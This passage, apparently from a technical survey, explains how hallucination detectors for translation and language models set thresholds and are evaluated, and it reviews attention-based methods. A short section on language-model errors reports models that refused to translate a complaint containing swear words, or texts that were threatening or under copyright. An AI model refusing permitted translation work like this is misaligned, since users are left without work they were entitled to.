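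The Sinhala–English study by Obeysekara and Jayatilleke mainly compares translation systems rather than detectors. They had eight systems translate 1,485 sentences and scored the results with total log-probability (Seq-Logprob without the averaging), LaBSE and their own detector, a multilingual language model trained on artificially inserted errors. They did not include a cross-attention detector, although all eight systems have cross-attention. On artificial errors, their detector had an AUROC of 0.972, against 0.880 for log-probability and 0.882 for LaBSE, but it had the advantage of training on errors of the same kind.

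On the real translations, the number of outputs the detector flagged ranged from 51 for the smaller of two NLLB-200 models to 433 for OPUS-MT. Nobody checked the flagged translations by hand, so it is unclear how many are hallucinations. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke found that the detector tends to flag harmless synonyms, such as "stated" for "said", and English subjects that colloquial Sinhala leaves out. It also flagged 4.5% of the correct translations in its own test data. Its rates for the two NLLB-200 models were 3.4% and 4.7%, so its alarms for them could all be false. The 29.2% rate for OPUS-MT is harder to explain by false alarms alone.

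## How thresholds are chosen and why they overfit

To use a detector, someone has to choose a threshold that determines which scores are bad enough to act on. The comparisons of detectors mostly didn't require choosing one in advance. AUROC needs no threshold, and the false positive rate at 90% recall uses a threshold set from the labels. In a live system, the threshold has to be set before anyone knows which translations are hallucinations.

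Some detectors also use a threshold to compute the score itself, such as the 0.2 cut-off in Attn-ign-SRC or the one that determines which distance Wass-Combo returns. Changing this inner threshold changes the ranking of translations and therefore the AUROC, unlike changing the outer threshold applied to the final score.

### Inspection by hand and fixed shares

The simplest method is to read examples and move the threshold until most of the flagged ones are bad. Bérard and colleagues set the thresholds of their training-data filter this way. The method requires only a reader who knows both languages. However, reading flagged examples shows how many are false alarms, not how many errors the detector missed.

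*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* used a similar check for BLASER 2.0-QE, which rates translations from 1 to 5. The study converts the rating into a hallucination score, 1 − BLASER/5, and flags translations that score 0.5 or above (a BLASER rating of 2.5 or below). Native speakers found severe errors in 97% of the flagged English–Chinese translations and 87% of the English–German ones. The German set had only 47 flagged translations, so the true figure could plausibly be from 75% to 94%. The check did not measure how many hallucinations scored just below 0.5. The researchers then used the same threshold for three other language pairs, for which nobody had done this check.

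Another simple method is to flag or discard a fixed share of the translations. Rikters and Fishel kept the better half of their back-translated sentences, regardless of how many were bad. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins took the worst 0.4% of scores from each method, about 5,000 translations. They expected a hallucination rate near the low end of earlier estimates of 0.2% to 2%, which came from noisier data or weaker models.

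Flagging a fixed share of translations requires a good guess at the error rate. If only 0.1% of the 1.3 million translations were hallucinations, even a perfect detector that had to flag 5,000 would find that at most 26% of them were hallucinations. If the rate rose to 2%, perhaps because users began submitting unfamiliar text, flagging 0.4% would miss at least four fifths of the hallucinations. This matters more for a live alarm than for choosing translations for people to read, which was the purpose of the 0.4% rule.

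### A percentile of clean scores

A percentile threshold is set at, for example, the value that 99% of scores fall below when the model translates clean text. This fixes the share of clean translations that the detector may flag, so the total number of flags can rise if the model starts to hallucinate more. The method requires no labelled hallucinations, but it assumes that the scores of non-hallucinated translations in live use have the same distribution as the clean scores.

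Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues examined Wass-Combo at a fixed threshold, the 99th percentile of scores for 100,000 clean translations, so about 1,000 of those translations scored above it. Most fully detached hallucinations also scored above it, but the scores of strongly detached and oscillatory ones varied widely, and some were similar to those of ordinary translations.

They set Wass-Combo's inner threshold in a similar way, at the 99.9th percentile of Wass-to-Unif scores for 250,000 good translations. An appendix compares four percentiles:

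| Percentile | Good translations above it | AUROC | False positive rate at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2,500 | 0.858 | 51.1% |
| 99.5 | 1,250 | 0.863 | 49.6% |
| 99.9 | 250 | 0.872 | 47.6% |
| 99.99 | 25 | 0.847 | 48.2% |

If the threshold is too low, Wass-Combo uses Wass-to-Unif for too many cases that Wass-to-Data would handle better. If it is too high, few fully detached hallucinations exceed it, and Wass-Combo does little better than Wass-to-Data alone (AUROC 0.842). AUROC varies by only 1.4 points between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, but at the 99.99th percentile the threshold depends on the 25 highest scores out of 250,000.

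Of the four percentiles tested, the 99.9th scores best on the same annotated translations used for the main results, so the reported AUROC of 0.872 may be slightly optimistic. But there is little sign of heavy tuning. For example, Wass-to-Data reached an AUROC of 0.844 when it compared each translation with reference translations within 20% of its length, but the team kept a 10% window and reported 0.842. Using more reference translations would also have helped slightly.

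### Tuning on labelled examples

With labelled hallucinations and labelled ordinary translations, a program can try every threshold and keep the one with the best F1 or the lowest cost. The result depends on how common hallucinations are in the labelled data. If a false alarm costs as much as a missed hallucination, it pays to flag a translation with score s when

f_H(s) / f_N(s) > (1 − π) / π

Here π is the share of hallucinations, f_H(s) is how common the score s is among hallucinations, and f_N(s) is how common it is among other translations. In the annotated German–English data, with 294 hallucinations and 3,121 other translations, the right-hand side is 10.6. At a live hallucination rate of 0.2%, it is 499. A score must therefore be about 47 times stronger evidence of hallucination to justify a flag in live use than in the annotated data. A threshold tuned on the annotated data would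 be much too loose, even if the detector ranked live translations as well as annotated ones.

### Rules that guarantee an error rate

Conformal methods make the percentile approach exact. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, compare a new score with n calibration scores from cases without hallucinations:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (1 + n)

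Suppose the calibration set contains 999 good translations, and four of them score at least as high as a new translation. The new translation's p-value is 5/1000, or 0.005, so a rule that flags p-values up to 0.01 would flag it. The rule's false alarm rate is at most 1% if a good translation's score is exchangeable with the calibration scores, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 scores is equally likely. A good translation then has a 1% chance of being among the ten highest.

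With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so guaranteeing a false alarm rate of 0.1% takes at least 999. An ordinary percentile lacks the small correction in the formula, so *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a study of failure detection in robots, describes its error level as approximate. With 100,000 clean scores the correction is negligible, and exchangeability is the more serious concern. For example, calibrating only on translations with the best COMET scores could set the threshold too low for acceptable but less polished ones.

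The 1% false alarm rate is also only an average over possible calibration sets. With any one set of 999, the actual rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%, and it has about a 46% chance of exceeding 1%. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a stricter rule, the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm, which uses the ranked scores to keep the error below a chosen level with high probability. Here, raising the threshold from the tenth-highest calibration score to the fifth-highest gives about 97% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 1%.

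These guarantees don't show that a detector finds hallucinations, because random scores would also satisfy them. With random scores, the rule would flag 1% of good translations and 1% of hallucinations. In experiments by Li and colleagues, with the false alarm rate held at 10%, the combined detector caught between 57% and 91% of the questions likely to produce hallucinations, depending on the language model and the question set.

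Their method combines four scores. If each score has a false alarm rate of 10% and any one can trigger an alarm, the combined rate can be as high as 40%. They therefore sort the four p-values and compare each with a stricter limit. For a combined rate of 10%, and leaving out a small safety factor, the limits are 1.2% for the smallest p-value, then 2.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. The method raises an alarm only if at least one p-value is within its limit.

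The formal guarantee did not fully apply to the main experiments because 1,000 calibration examples were too few. The limits were also adjusted empirically to reach the 10% rate. Merging two question sets to get 3,000 calibration examples improved detection slightly in most cases, but examples from another question set are less likely to be exchangeable with the test questions.

Calibrating on known hallucinations can guarantee recall instead. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) and *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) do this for answers from language models. With 599 known hallucinations and a target recall of 90%, the threshold is the 60th-lowest of their scores. When this rank is not a whole number, the formula in *The Semantic Illusion* rounds it up, although the guarantee requires rounding down. The paper uses roughly 600 examples per data set, so this changes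 recall by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Recall guarantees are hard to obtain for translation. The German–English data has only 294 hallucinations. Detectors helped select them, so a threshold that catches 90% of them could catch a much smaller share in live use.

### Why catching every known error can mean little

A threshold overfits when it fits accidental features of the examples used to choose it. Attention-based detectors are especially prone to this because there are few known hallucinations and many possible detectors. With 48 attention heads, four statistics, ten cut-offs, and the choice of whether to include EOS, there are 3,840 candidate detectors.

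Suppose a team knows of ten hallucinations, and a detector it fixed in advance catches all ten. If this detector missed 26% of hallucinations in general, the chance of catching ten out of ten would be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the detector misses no more than 26% of new hallucinations like these. For n known cases, the bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 26% bound still holds if the team fixed the statistic in advance and used the ten examples only to lower the threshold to the lowest of their scores. The ten known hallucinations have only a 5% chance of all scoring above the threshold that would miss 26% of all hallucinations. However, lowering the threshold may cause many more false alarms.

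Searching among different detectors does invalidate the bound. Suppose the team tries 100 detectors that would each catch 70% of new hallucinations. Each has a 2.8% chance of catching all ten known cases. If their errors are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the 100 does. The team would probably choose that detector and report 100% recall, although it would miss 30% of new hallucinations. Real detectors share many of their errors, which makes a perfect result by luck less likely, but the bound is still invalid.

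A team that records every candidate can correct for the search by dividing the 5% by the number of candidates:

| Known hallucinations, all caught | Bound on the miss rate, one detector | Bound on the miss rate, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 53% |
| 30 | 10% | 22% |
| 100 | 3% | 7% |
| 300 | 1% | 2.5% |

If the team adjusted layers and cut-offs by eye without counting the combinations it tried, it has no valid bound. The team can solve this by labelling new examples and testing the chosen detector on them. Retesting it on the ten examples used for the search can't reveal the overfitting, because the team chose the detector for its success on those examples.

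Even the direction of a score can be overfitted. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested six detection methods on answers from small language models and found that three tended to score correct answers as more likely to be hallucinated than actual hallucinations. Cherif reversed those three scores and reported results on the same answers. For one of the three, which checks claims against retrieved documents, the reversal suited some subsets of the data but lowered the AUROC over all answers, which was 0.454 and would have been 0.546 without the reversal.

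### What AUROC hides

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high even when a threshold no longer works. Suppose one model's good translations have Attn-to-EOS scores from 0.05 to 0.30, and its hallucinations score from 0.60 to 0.95. In a second model with a strong sink, good translations score from 0.70 to 0.86 and hallucinations from 0.90 to 0.97. The AUROC is 1 for both models, but a threshold of 0.5, which separates good translations from hallucinations in the first, flags every translation by the second.

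A method can have a good AUROC even if a score of 0.5 doesn't correspond to a 50% chance of hallucination. In Cherif's tests, a method that measures agreement between repeated answers had the second-highest AUROC (0.638). Most of its scores were between 0.05 and 0.20, but hallucinations made up 39% to 69% of the answers with those scores. A threshold of 0.5 would have missed most of the hallucinations.

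AUROC also gives most of its weight to false positive rates that would be unacceptable in live use. It equals the average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so rates above 10% get nine tenths of the weight. If 0.2% of translations are hallucinations and the false positive rate is 10%, fewer than 2% of flagged translations are hallucinations, even if the detector catches every one.

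A false positive rate of 1% sounds much better, but most flags are still wrong. Among 100,000 translations with a hallucination rate of 0.2%, there are 200 hallucinations, and a detector with 90% recall catches 180. It also flags 1% of the other 99,800, or 998 translations. Only 180 of its 1,178 flags are right, about 15%. The table shows how this changes with the hallucination rate and the false positive rate:

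| Hallucination rate | False positive rate | Correct flags per 100,000 | False flags per 100,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1,800 | 980 | 65% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 180 | 998 | 15% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 180 | 100 | 64% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The third row is optimistic because a threshold strict enough to reduce false alarms tenfold would usually also lower recall. The last row uses the share of English–German translations that BLASER flagged in the study described above.

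Whether 15% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. It would be a poor basis for warning users, but it may be fine for triggering a second attempt, which takes little compute. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins had their model generate several alternatives for each flagged translation and kept the one that scored best. The share of correct translations among the flagged sentences rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to about a third of its earlier level. A false alarm in such a system uses some extra computing time and occasionally replaces a good translation with a worse one.

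The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the share of false flags in a batch of translations directly, aiming to keep the average share below a chosen level q. *GridAnchor* (2026), a system for checking messages between AI agents that run energy networks, uses this procedure. It sorts the p-values of all m claims under test, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most q × i/m, and flags the i claims with the smallest p-values. In a batch of 100,000 translations with q set to 50%, flagging 360 requires p-values of 0.0018 or less. This agrees with the base-rate calculation, since 180 correct flags and 180 false ones correspond to a false positive rate of about 0.18%.

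### Thresholds on new data

Cut-offs often fail outside the setting in which they were chosen. Earlier work on translation of unfamiliar subject matter treated a score below 1% on chrF2, a measure of overlap with a human translation, as a sign of hallucination. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins applied that cut-off to 1.3 million translations of familiar material, and it flagged only two of them.

Cherif tested transfer between subject areas by choosing the threshold with the best F1 in one area and applying it to another. Each area had 200 answers, from four small models answering 50 questions. The table shows F1 averaged over the six methods:

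| Threshold chosen on | Common sense (2.5% hallucinated) | Open questions (74%) | Science (93%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Open questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The transfer results mostly reflect the very different base rates of hallucination, as Cherif also concludes. Thresholds appear to transfer well between open questions and science, but flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.85 on open questions and 0.96 on science. On common sense, it would give 0.05, about the same as the imported thresholds. The common-sense figures are particularly uncertain because only five of the 200 answers were hallucinations.

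Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, tested whether a detector trained on one model works on another. Their detector is a small neural network that reads the 20 highest log-probabilities at each step of an answer. Its F1, averaged over the two classes, fell from 0.670 to 0.540 when the version trained on Llama 3.1-8B was applied to Qwen 2.5-7B, and from 0.627 to 0.51 in the other direction. Random guessing in proportion to the class sizes would score 0.507. The experiment transferred the whole detector, not just its threshold, so part of the drop may come from worse ranking as well as from a misplaced threshold. Shapiro and colleagues recommend training a separate detector for each model, which takes a few minutes on one graphics processor.

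The BLASER study shows how much a conclusion can depend on the threshold even when nothing else changes. It fine-tuned ALMA-7B-R, a language model built for translation, to prefer good translations over its own hallucinations. It then counted flagged translations among almost half a million test sentences per language pair:

| Threshold | English–German, before | English–German, after | Average of five pairs, before | Average of five pairs, after | Average reduction |
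|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 39 | 1 | 599 | 24 | 96% |
| 0.45 | 59 | 6 | 1,606 | 209 | 87% |
| 0.40 | 199 | 111 | 5,044 | 1,282 | 75% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 flags five times as many German translations from the original model, and the reduction from fine-tuning shrinks from 97% to 44%. Some of the extra flags are probably ordinary errors, since hallucinations are harder to distinguish from other translations at lower thresholds. But the fine-tuned model looks best at 0.5, which was also the threshold used to select its training examples, and most of its remaining flagged translations score just above it. Fine-tuning reduced flagged translations at every threshold, so the improvement is real, but its size depends heavily on the threshold.

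Cherif, Shapiro and colleagues, and the BLASER study show that thresholds for hallucination scores can fail to transfer. Because none of the scores in these studies is an attention statistic, the results don't measure how badly attention thresholds transfer.

The closest evidence on whether attention thresholds transfer comes from the Romanian–English and Nepali–English tests by Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues. To catch 90% of the hallucinations, Attn-ign-SRC had to flag 0.9% of the other Romanian translations but 100% of the other Nepali ones. Each language pair had its own threshold, so this doesn't test transfer directly, but it shows that no threshold would have been useful for Nepali. The same is true of Wass-Combo on HalOmi, where its ranking was close to guessing.

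Attention thresholds probably transfer poorly even where the ranking remains accurate, because the normal amount of attention on EOS varies with the model, the target language and even the model's random initialization.

### A procedure for setting a threshold

The following steps avoid most of these problems:

1. Divide the data before computing any scores. One part is for calibration and can be unlabelled if hallucinations are rare in it. The other two parts need labels, one for choosing the detector and one for testing it. Sentences from the same document should stay in the same part. For Wass-to-Data, the calibration translations must also be separate from the stored references, because otherwise each would match itself at a distance of zero.
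2. Choose the statistic, the layer and any inner cut-offs on the tuning data, and keep a record of every combination tried.
3. Set the outer threshold at a percentile of the calibration scores, separately for each model and language pair. *GridAnchor* similarly calibrates each of its six types of claim separately. For a statistic that depends on sentence length, such as Attn-ign-SRC, it also makes sense to calibrate short and long sentences separately. The 99.9th percentile allows about 100 false alarms per 100,000 clean translations, and setting it takes at least 10,000 calibration scores if it is to rest on ten or more extreme ones.
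4. Run the detector once on the test data. Report recall and false alarms at several percentiles, such as 99, 99.5 and 99.9, along with the number of hallucinations behind each figure. If one method beats another at only one of these percentiles, there is little reason to prefer it.
5. Read a random sample of translations that the detector did not flag. If 3,000 of them contain no hallucinations, up to about 0.1% of the unflagged translations could still be hallucinations. For a detector that catches 180 per 100,000, recall could then be as low as 64%. Even a large sample therefore gives only a rough check on recall.
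6. Recalibrate whenever the model, its vocabulary, the decoding settings or the kind of text changes. A first check needs no labels. On 10,000 ordinary sentences, a threshold at the 99th percentile should flag about 100, and a count below 80 or above 120 suggests that the scores have shifted. A normal count doesn't show that recall is unchanged, and the old hallucinations can't settle this either, because the retrained model may translate those sentences correctly. Measuring recall again requires new labels for the new model's output.

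## Attention signals in language models and speech models

The statistics described so far come from models with a separate encoder and decoder. Most large language models have only a decoder, without cross-attention. To translate with one, a user prompts it with an instruction and the source sentence, and the model continues the text with the translation. Each head compares the current token with itself and every earlier token, so its attention weights, which sum to 1, are divided among the instruction, the source and the translation so far.

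### Finding the source in a larger matrix

Suppose the prompt consists of a start token, the four tokens of "Translate into English:" and the German sentence *Die Katze schläft heute*. The model has written "The" and is about to write "cat". One head might have these weights:

| Part of the sequence | Weight |
|---|---|
| Start token | 0.70 |
| Four instruction tokens | 0.01 each |
| *Katze* | 0.14 |
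| The other three German words | 0.01 each |
| "The" | 0.09 |

A detector that uses attention to the source has to extract the four German columns, which hold only 17% of the weight. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives *Katze* 82%, as in matrix C. Without rescaling, four rows like this one would give each German word a total of 0.17, and Attn-ign-SRC would count the whole sentence as ignored. It is also easy to pick the wrong row because, as *LEMON* (2026) points out, the query at the preceding position produces each token. The weights used to produce "cat" are therefore in the row for "The".

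The attention sink is usually the start token, not EOS. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) ranks tokens by the attention they receive from later tokens. In Llama 3.2-3B, the top-ranked token was almost always in the prompt, which fits the paper's observation that this token is typically the start token.

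Attention on the start token can't bring in information about the source, because a token in a decoder can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The start token's vector is therefore the same whatever sentence follows. Tokens after the source, such as a line break or the first words of the translation, can pick up source information in lower layers. Later tokens can then get that information by attending to these tokens instead of the source words, so low attention on the source words doesn't prove that the model is ignoring the source.

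### Refusals, comments and small additions

Language models also make different mistakes when they translate. Vasileva and Sim cite an earlier survey in which language models' hallucinations were mostly off-target translations (into the wrong language), extra text and failed attempts to translate. In one of Vasileva and Sim's own examples, a model was given a complaint, with swear words, about a file that wouldn't open. It apologised and offered to translate a more polite version. Other models refused because a text was threatening or under copyright. Given "1/3" to translate into Japanese, a model replied that a fraction needs no translation, then explained how to write it in Japanese.

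There is less reason to expect low attention on the source with these errors. The refusal responds to swear words in the source, and the comment about "1/3" describes the source, so the model may well have attended to the source in both cases. An off-target translation can follow the source word by word in the wrong language. Language identification software, or a search for stock phrases such as "I apologize", would probably catch many of these errors more reliably than attention.

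Small, plausible additions are much harder to find. Vasileva and Sim's evaluation software receives only the finished translation, so they could not use attention weights. They ran a separate word aligner and flagged any two or more consecutive target words with no counterpart in the source. In public test data, this method found all 54 overgenerations, mostly refusals and comments, with a precision of 89%. In 197 English–Italian translations with 22 small additions, it found 17 but also raised 59 false alarms. Vasileva and Sim attribute the five misses to single-word additions, such as "breathtaking" in a description of a sea view.

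Many of the false alarms came from poor alignments or free wording. For example, the aligner failed to link "get" to the three Italian words that translated it. Three of the 59 were explicitation, in which a translator deliberately makes something clearer. Newer models also do this, such as when they expand "NSW" to "New South Wales". Attention-based detectors would probably raise similar false alarms, because "Wales" is as easy to predict after "New South" as "gentlemen" is after "ladies and".

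### Attention on the prompt versus the model's own output

The best-known attention-based detector for language models compares attention on the prompt with attention on the text generated so far. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, define a lookback ratio for every head at every step:

lookback ratio = average weight per prompt token / (average weight per prompt token + average weight per output token)

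Using averages instead of totals keeps a prompt from dominating the ratio merely because it is long. In the example above, the nine prompt tokens have an average weight of 0.101 and the one output token has a weight of 0.09, so the ratio is 0.53.

The ratio counts the start token as part of the prompt, so it doesn't distinguish attention to the source from attention to the sink. If 0.13 of the weight moved from *Katze* to the start token, the model would almost stop attending to the German words, but the ratio would still be 0.53. A version that used only the four source words in place of the prompt would fall from 0.32 to 0.10. This narrower ratio seems better for translation.

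Chuang and colleagues do not set a cut-off for the ratio by hand. They average each head's ratio over a stretch of text and train a logistic regression classifier on the results:

P(correct) = σ(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + b)

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the heads' ratios. The classifier learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples, and σ turns the sum into a probability. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the model studied, has 1,024 heads, with one ratio per head.

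The examples were 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions about a given document. GPT-4o marked the hallucinated passages, and its judgements matched human ones in 97% of a 70-example check. The table compares the AUROC of the lookback ratios with that of a classifier trained on the model's hidden states (the internal vectors for each token) at layer 28:

| Features and type of passage | Questions only | Questions → summaries | Summaries only | Summaries → questions |
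|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios, marked passages | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.888 | 0.820 |
| Hidden states, marked passages | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.833 | 0.847 |
| Lookback ratios, eight-token windows | 0.871 | 0.661 | 0.853 | 0.660 |
| Hidden states, eight-token windows | 0.973 | 0.577 | 0.952 | 0.588 |

The arrows show transfer from the training task to a different test task. In the first two rows, the classifier receives passages whose boundaries GPT-4o has marked. A live detector isn't given the start and end of a hallucination, so the eight-token windows are more realistic. On these windows, lookback ratios transfer better than hidden states, but their AUROC of 0.66 is still low.

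Scores within one task may also be too high if the training and test data share text. Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, split the same data so that no text appeared in both parts, and scored single tokens. In this test, the original Lookback Lens had an AUROC of 0.71 on questions and 0.72 on summaries. Judging one token is harder than judging a passage, so the split may explain only part of the drop. Their own detector, which treats tokens as points in a network and attention weights as the links between them, reached 0.75 on both tasks.

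In the learned weights, more attention on the prompt indicated correct text for some heads and a hallucination for others, so hallucination is not simply a matter of too little attention on the prompt. When transferred from questions to summaries, a classifier limited to the 100 most important heads of the first kind had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.83 for one using the 100 most important heads regardless of kind. Chuang and colleagues suggest that heads of the second kind keep the output consistent with itself, so they should attend to earlier output.

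### SinkProbe

Binkowski and colleagues base their detector, SinkProbe, on the sinks themselves. With the T tokens numbered from 0, the sink score of token i in one head is

sᵢ = (1 / (T − i)) Σᵤ₌ᵢ Aᵤᵢ

where Aᵤᵢ is the attention from token u to token i and the sum runs to the end of the text. This is the token's coverage divided by the number of rows that could attend to it, so early tokens don't score higher merely because more tokens follow them. The rows include the prompt's own tokens as well as the output.

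SinkProbe sorts the scores in each head and keeps the highest few, whichever tokens they belong to. The reported feature counts imply ten per head, or 6,720 features for the 672 heads of Llama 3.2-3B. A logistic regression classifier then learns a weight for each feature. The highest score usually belongs to the start token, but lower-ranked scores increasingly belong to tokens in the answer. Accuracy rose most when the number of scores kept per head increased from two to five, so the lower-ranked scores evidently add information.

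The tests covered four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven sets of factual questions or mathematical problems. SinkProbe had the best AUROC among attention-based detectors in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, and its scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.90 overall. But in 21 of those 23, its lead over the runner-up was less than 2%, which is often smaller than the variation between splits of the data. Lookback ratios frequently scored nearly as well.

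Binkowski and colleagues also report that the classifier relies mostly on sinks with long value vectors. Unlike the near-empty EOS sinks in some translation models, these sinks can affect many later tokens, so SinkProbe would measure more than attention that has little effect. The evidence is indirect. For tokens that mattered to the classifier, they compared the length of the attention output in hallucinated and correct answers, layer by layer. In Llama 3.2-3B, the difference and the classifier's weights both peaked in the middle layers, but some other layers did not fit the pattern. The output's length depends on attention weights as well as value vectors, so larger attention weights could produce the same result. The start token's value vectors are the same for every prompt, so they can't differ between correct and hallucinated answers. Binkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their result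 does not establish a cause.

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, adapts the idea behind Wass-to-Unif, the distance from uniform attention. For a row over T tokens with entropy H, the measure is log T − H, which is 0 for evenly spread attention and log T if one token has all the weight. A classifier trained on each head's average had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.95 on questions and mathematics. Attention within the prompt alone gave 0.77 on one set of trivia questions, compared with 0.87 for attention during the answer, so part of the signal was present before the model had written anything. It may partly reflect which questions are difficult.

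### Attention-based uncertainty tested on translation

Lookback Lens, SinkProbe and van Dijk's measure were not tested on translation, but RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification) was. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) noticed that in a few heads, attention on the previous token drops when the model writes something false. When asked what Henry VIII holds in a portrait, Llama 3.1-8B wrongly mentioned a falcon, and one head's attention on the previous token fell sharply at that word.

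RAUQ needs no labelled examples. It works as follows:

1. In each layer, it selects the head with the highest average attention on the preceding token.
2. It gives the first output token a confidence c₁ equal to the token's probability.
3. For each later token, it computes cₜ = αPₜ + (1 − α)aₜcₜ₋₁, where Pₜ is the token's probability and aₜ is the selected head's attention on the preceding token.
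4. It averages −log cₜ over the output and takes the highest result among the middle third of the layers.

Suppose α is 0.2, the new token has a probability of 0.9, and the previous token's confidence is also 0.9. If the attention weight is 0.8, the new token's confidence is 0.18 + 0.576, or 0.756. If the weight drops to 0.2, confidence falls to 0.324, although the token's probability is still 0.9. With α set to 1, attention has no effect, and RAUQ ranks outputs as Seq-Logprob does.

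Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on sentences from two translation competitions, WMT14 and WMT19. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much average quality rises as a system discards its most uncertain outputs. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. For Llama 3.1-8B, RAUQ scored 0.394 on WMT14 and 0.509 on WMT19, compared with 0.176 and 0.179 for an older attention score that uses no token probabilities. With Gemma-2 9B, its average on translation was 0.051 above the next-best method. RAUQ added only 0.3% to the running time.

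These results show that RAUQ can rank translations by quality, but not that it can detect hallucinations. The evaluation used COMET to measure quality, and most low-scoring translations may contain only ordinary errors. RAUQ also doesn't measure attention to the source. Its attention component has less influence on scores for the instruction-tuned models that people usually ask for translations, because Vazhentsev and colleagues set α to 0.9 for these models and 0.2 for the others.

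### Speech models

Some speech models convert a recording into a sequence of audio tokens and put them in a language model's prompt, followed by an instruction to transcribe or translate. Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, tested attention-based detection on two of them, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B. They computed four features for each head and averaged them over the output:

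- **Audio ratio:** attention on the audio as a share of attention on the audio and earlier output together. Unlike the lookback ratio, it uses totals and leaves out the instruction.
- **Audio consistency:** the correlation between the audio weights at one step and the next.
- **Audio entropy:** the entropy of the audio weights after rescaling them to sum to 1.
- **Text entropy:** the same calculation for the text in the prompt.

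Audio consistency, like several of the older statistics, measures whether attention moves. In one Voxtral head, attention advanced steadily through the recording during a correct transcription but stayed near the beginning during a hallucination. Attention did not shift to the instruction or the earlier output, so the audio ratio would probably have missed the hallucination in that head. Across all heads, though, the audio ratio was the best single feature on the validation data.

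Waldendorf and colleagues trained logistic regression classifiers on 40,000 recordings in English, German, French and Spanish from VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches. An automatic rule labelled a transcription as hallucinated if it had enough word errors and differed enough in meaning from the correct text. Among 1,950 transcriptions that people checked, 98% of those the rule flagged were hallucinations, but it found only 44% of all hallucinations. The rule labelled many milder hallucinations as normal, so the classifiers learned mainly from severe ones.

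The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC). Random guessing would score the share of hallucinations in the data, which was about 0.03 for the parliamentary speeches, 0.16 to 0.21 for CALLHOME (noisy telephone conversations), and 0.05 for translation. The baselines include uncertainty scores and RAUQ.

| Test | Qwen, best baseline | Qwen, attention classifier | Voxtral, best baseline | Voxtral, attention classifier |
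|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speeches | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Transcribing telephone calls | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Translation, after training on translation | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Translation, after training on transcription | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The attention classifiers did clearly better than the baselines on data like their training data, but worse elsewhere. On telephone calls, Qwen's classifiers flagged 67% to 79% of the transcriptions, although only 21% were hallucinated. Waldendorf and colleagues mostly blame a badly placed threshold, because PR-AUC was about as high as on the parliamentary speeches. But hallucinations were much more common in the calls, which makes a high PR-AUC easier to reach, so the ranking probably got worse too.

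For translation, the 5% of outputs with the lowest scores on XCOMET, an automatic quality measure, counted as hallucinations. This labels 5% of outputs as hallucinated even if none are, so the result concerns very bad translations. The classifiers that used all four features caught only 18% of these for Qwen and 27% for Voxtral. RAUQ had a PR-AUC of 0.25 for Qwen, no better than the average entropy of the model's word probabilities, and did slightly worse than that baseline for Voxtral.

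The different labels may also explain part of the failed transfer from transcription to translation. Another likely reason is that the two tasks depend on different heads. For each feature, between 8% and 32% of the 50 most useful heads were the same in both tasks, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This suggests that the tasks share some signal, but not much.

### What learned weights change

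Unlike the older statistics, a trained classifier doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which layer to use, whether high attention on a token is good or bad, or where to put a cut-off for ignored words. It can also ignore idle heads, which would otherwise make an average less informative. It still needs a threshold on its final probability, as the telephone calls show, and it needs labelled examples. Chuang and colleagues say Lookback Lens needs about 1,000 to 2,000 of them.

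With 3,840 features and only 1,178 hallucinations to learn from, the full Voxtral classifier risked overfitting. Waldendorf and colleagues trained it on five portions of the data with a penalty that sets unhelpful weights to zero, then kept only the 99 features that had nonzero weights in at least four of the five. With these features alone, PR-AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.66 on parliamentary speeches but rose from 0.55 to 0.64 on telephone calls, above the best baseline. The larger classifier had evidently learned some patterns specific to its training data.

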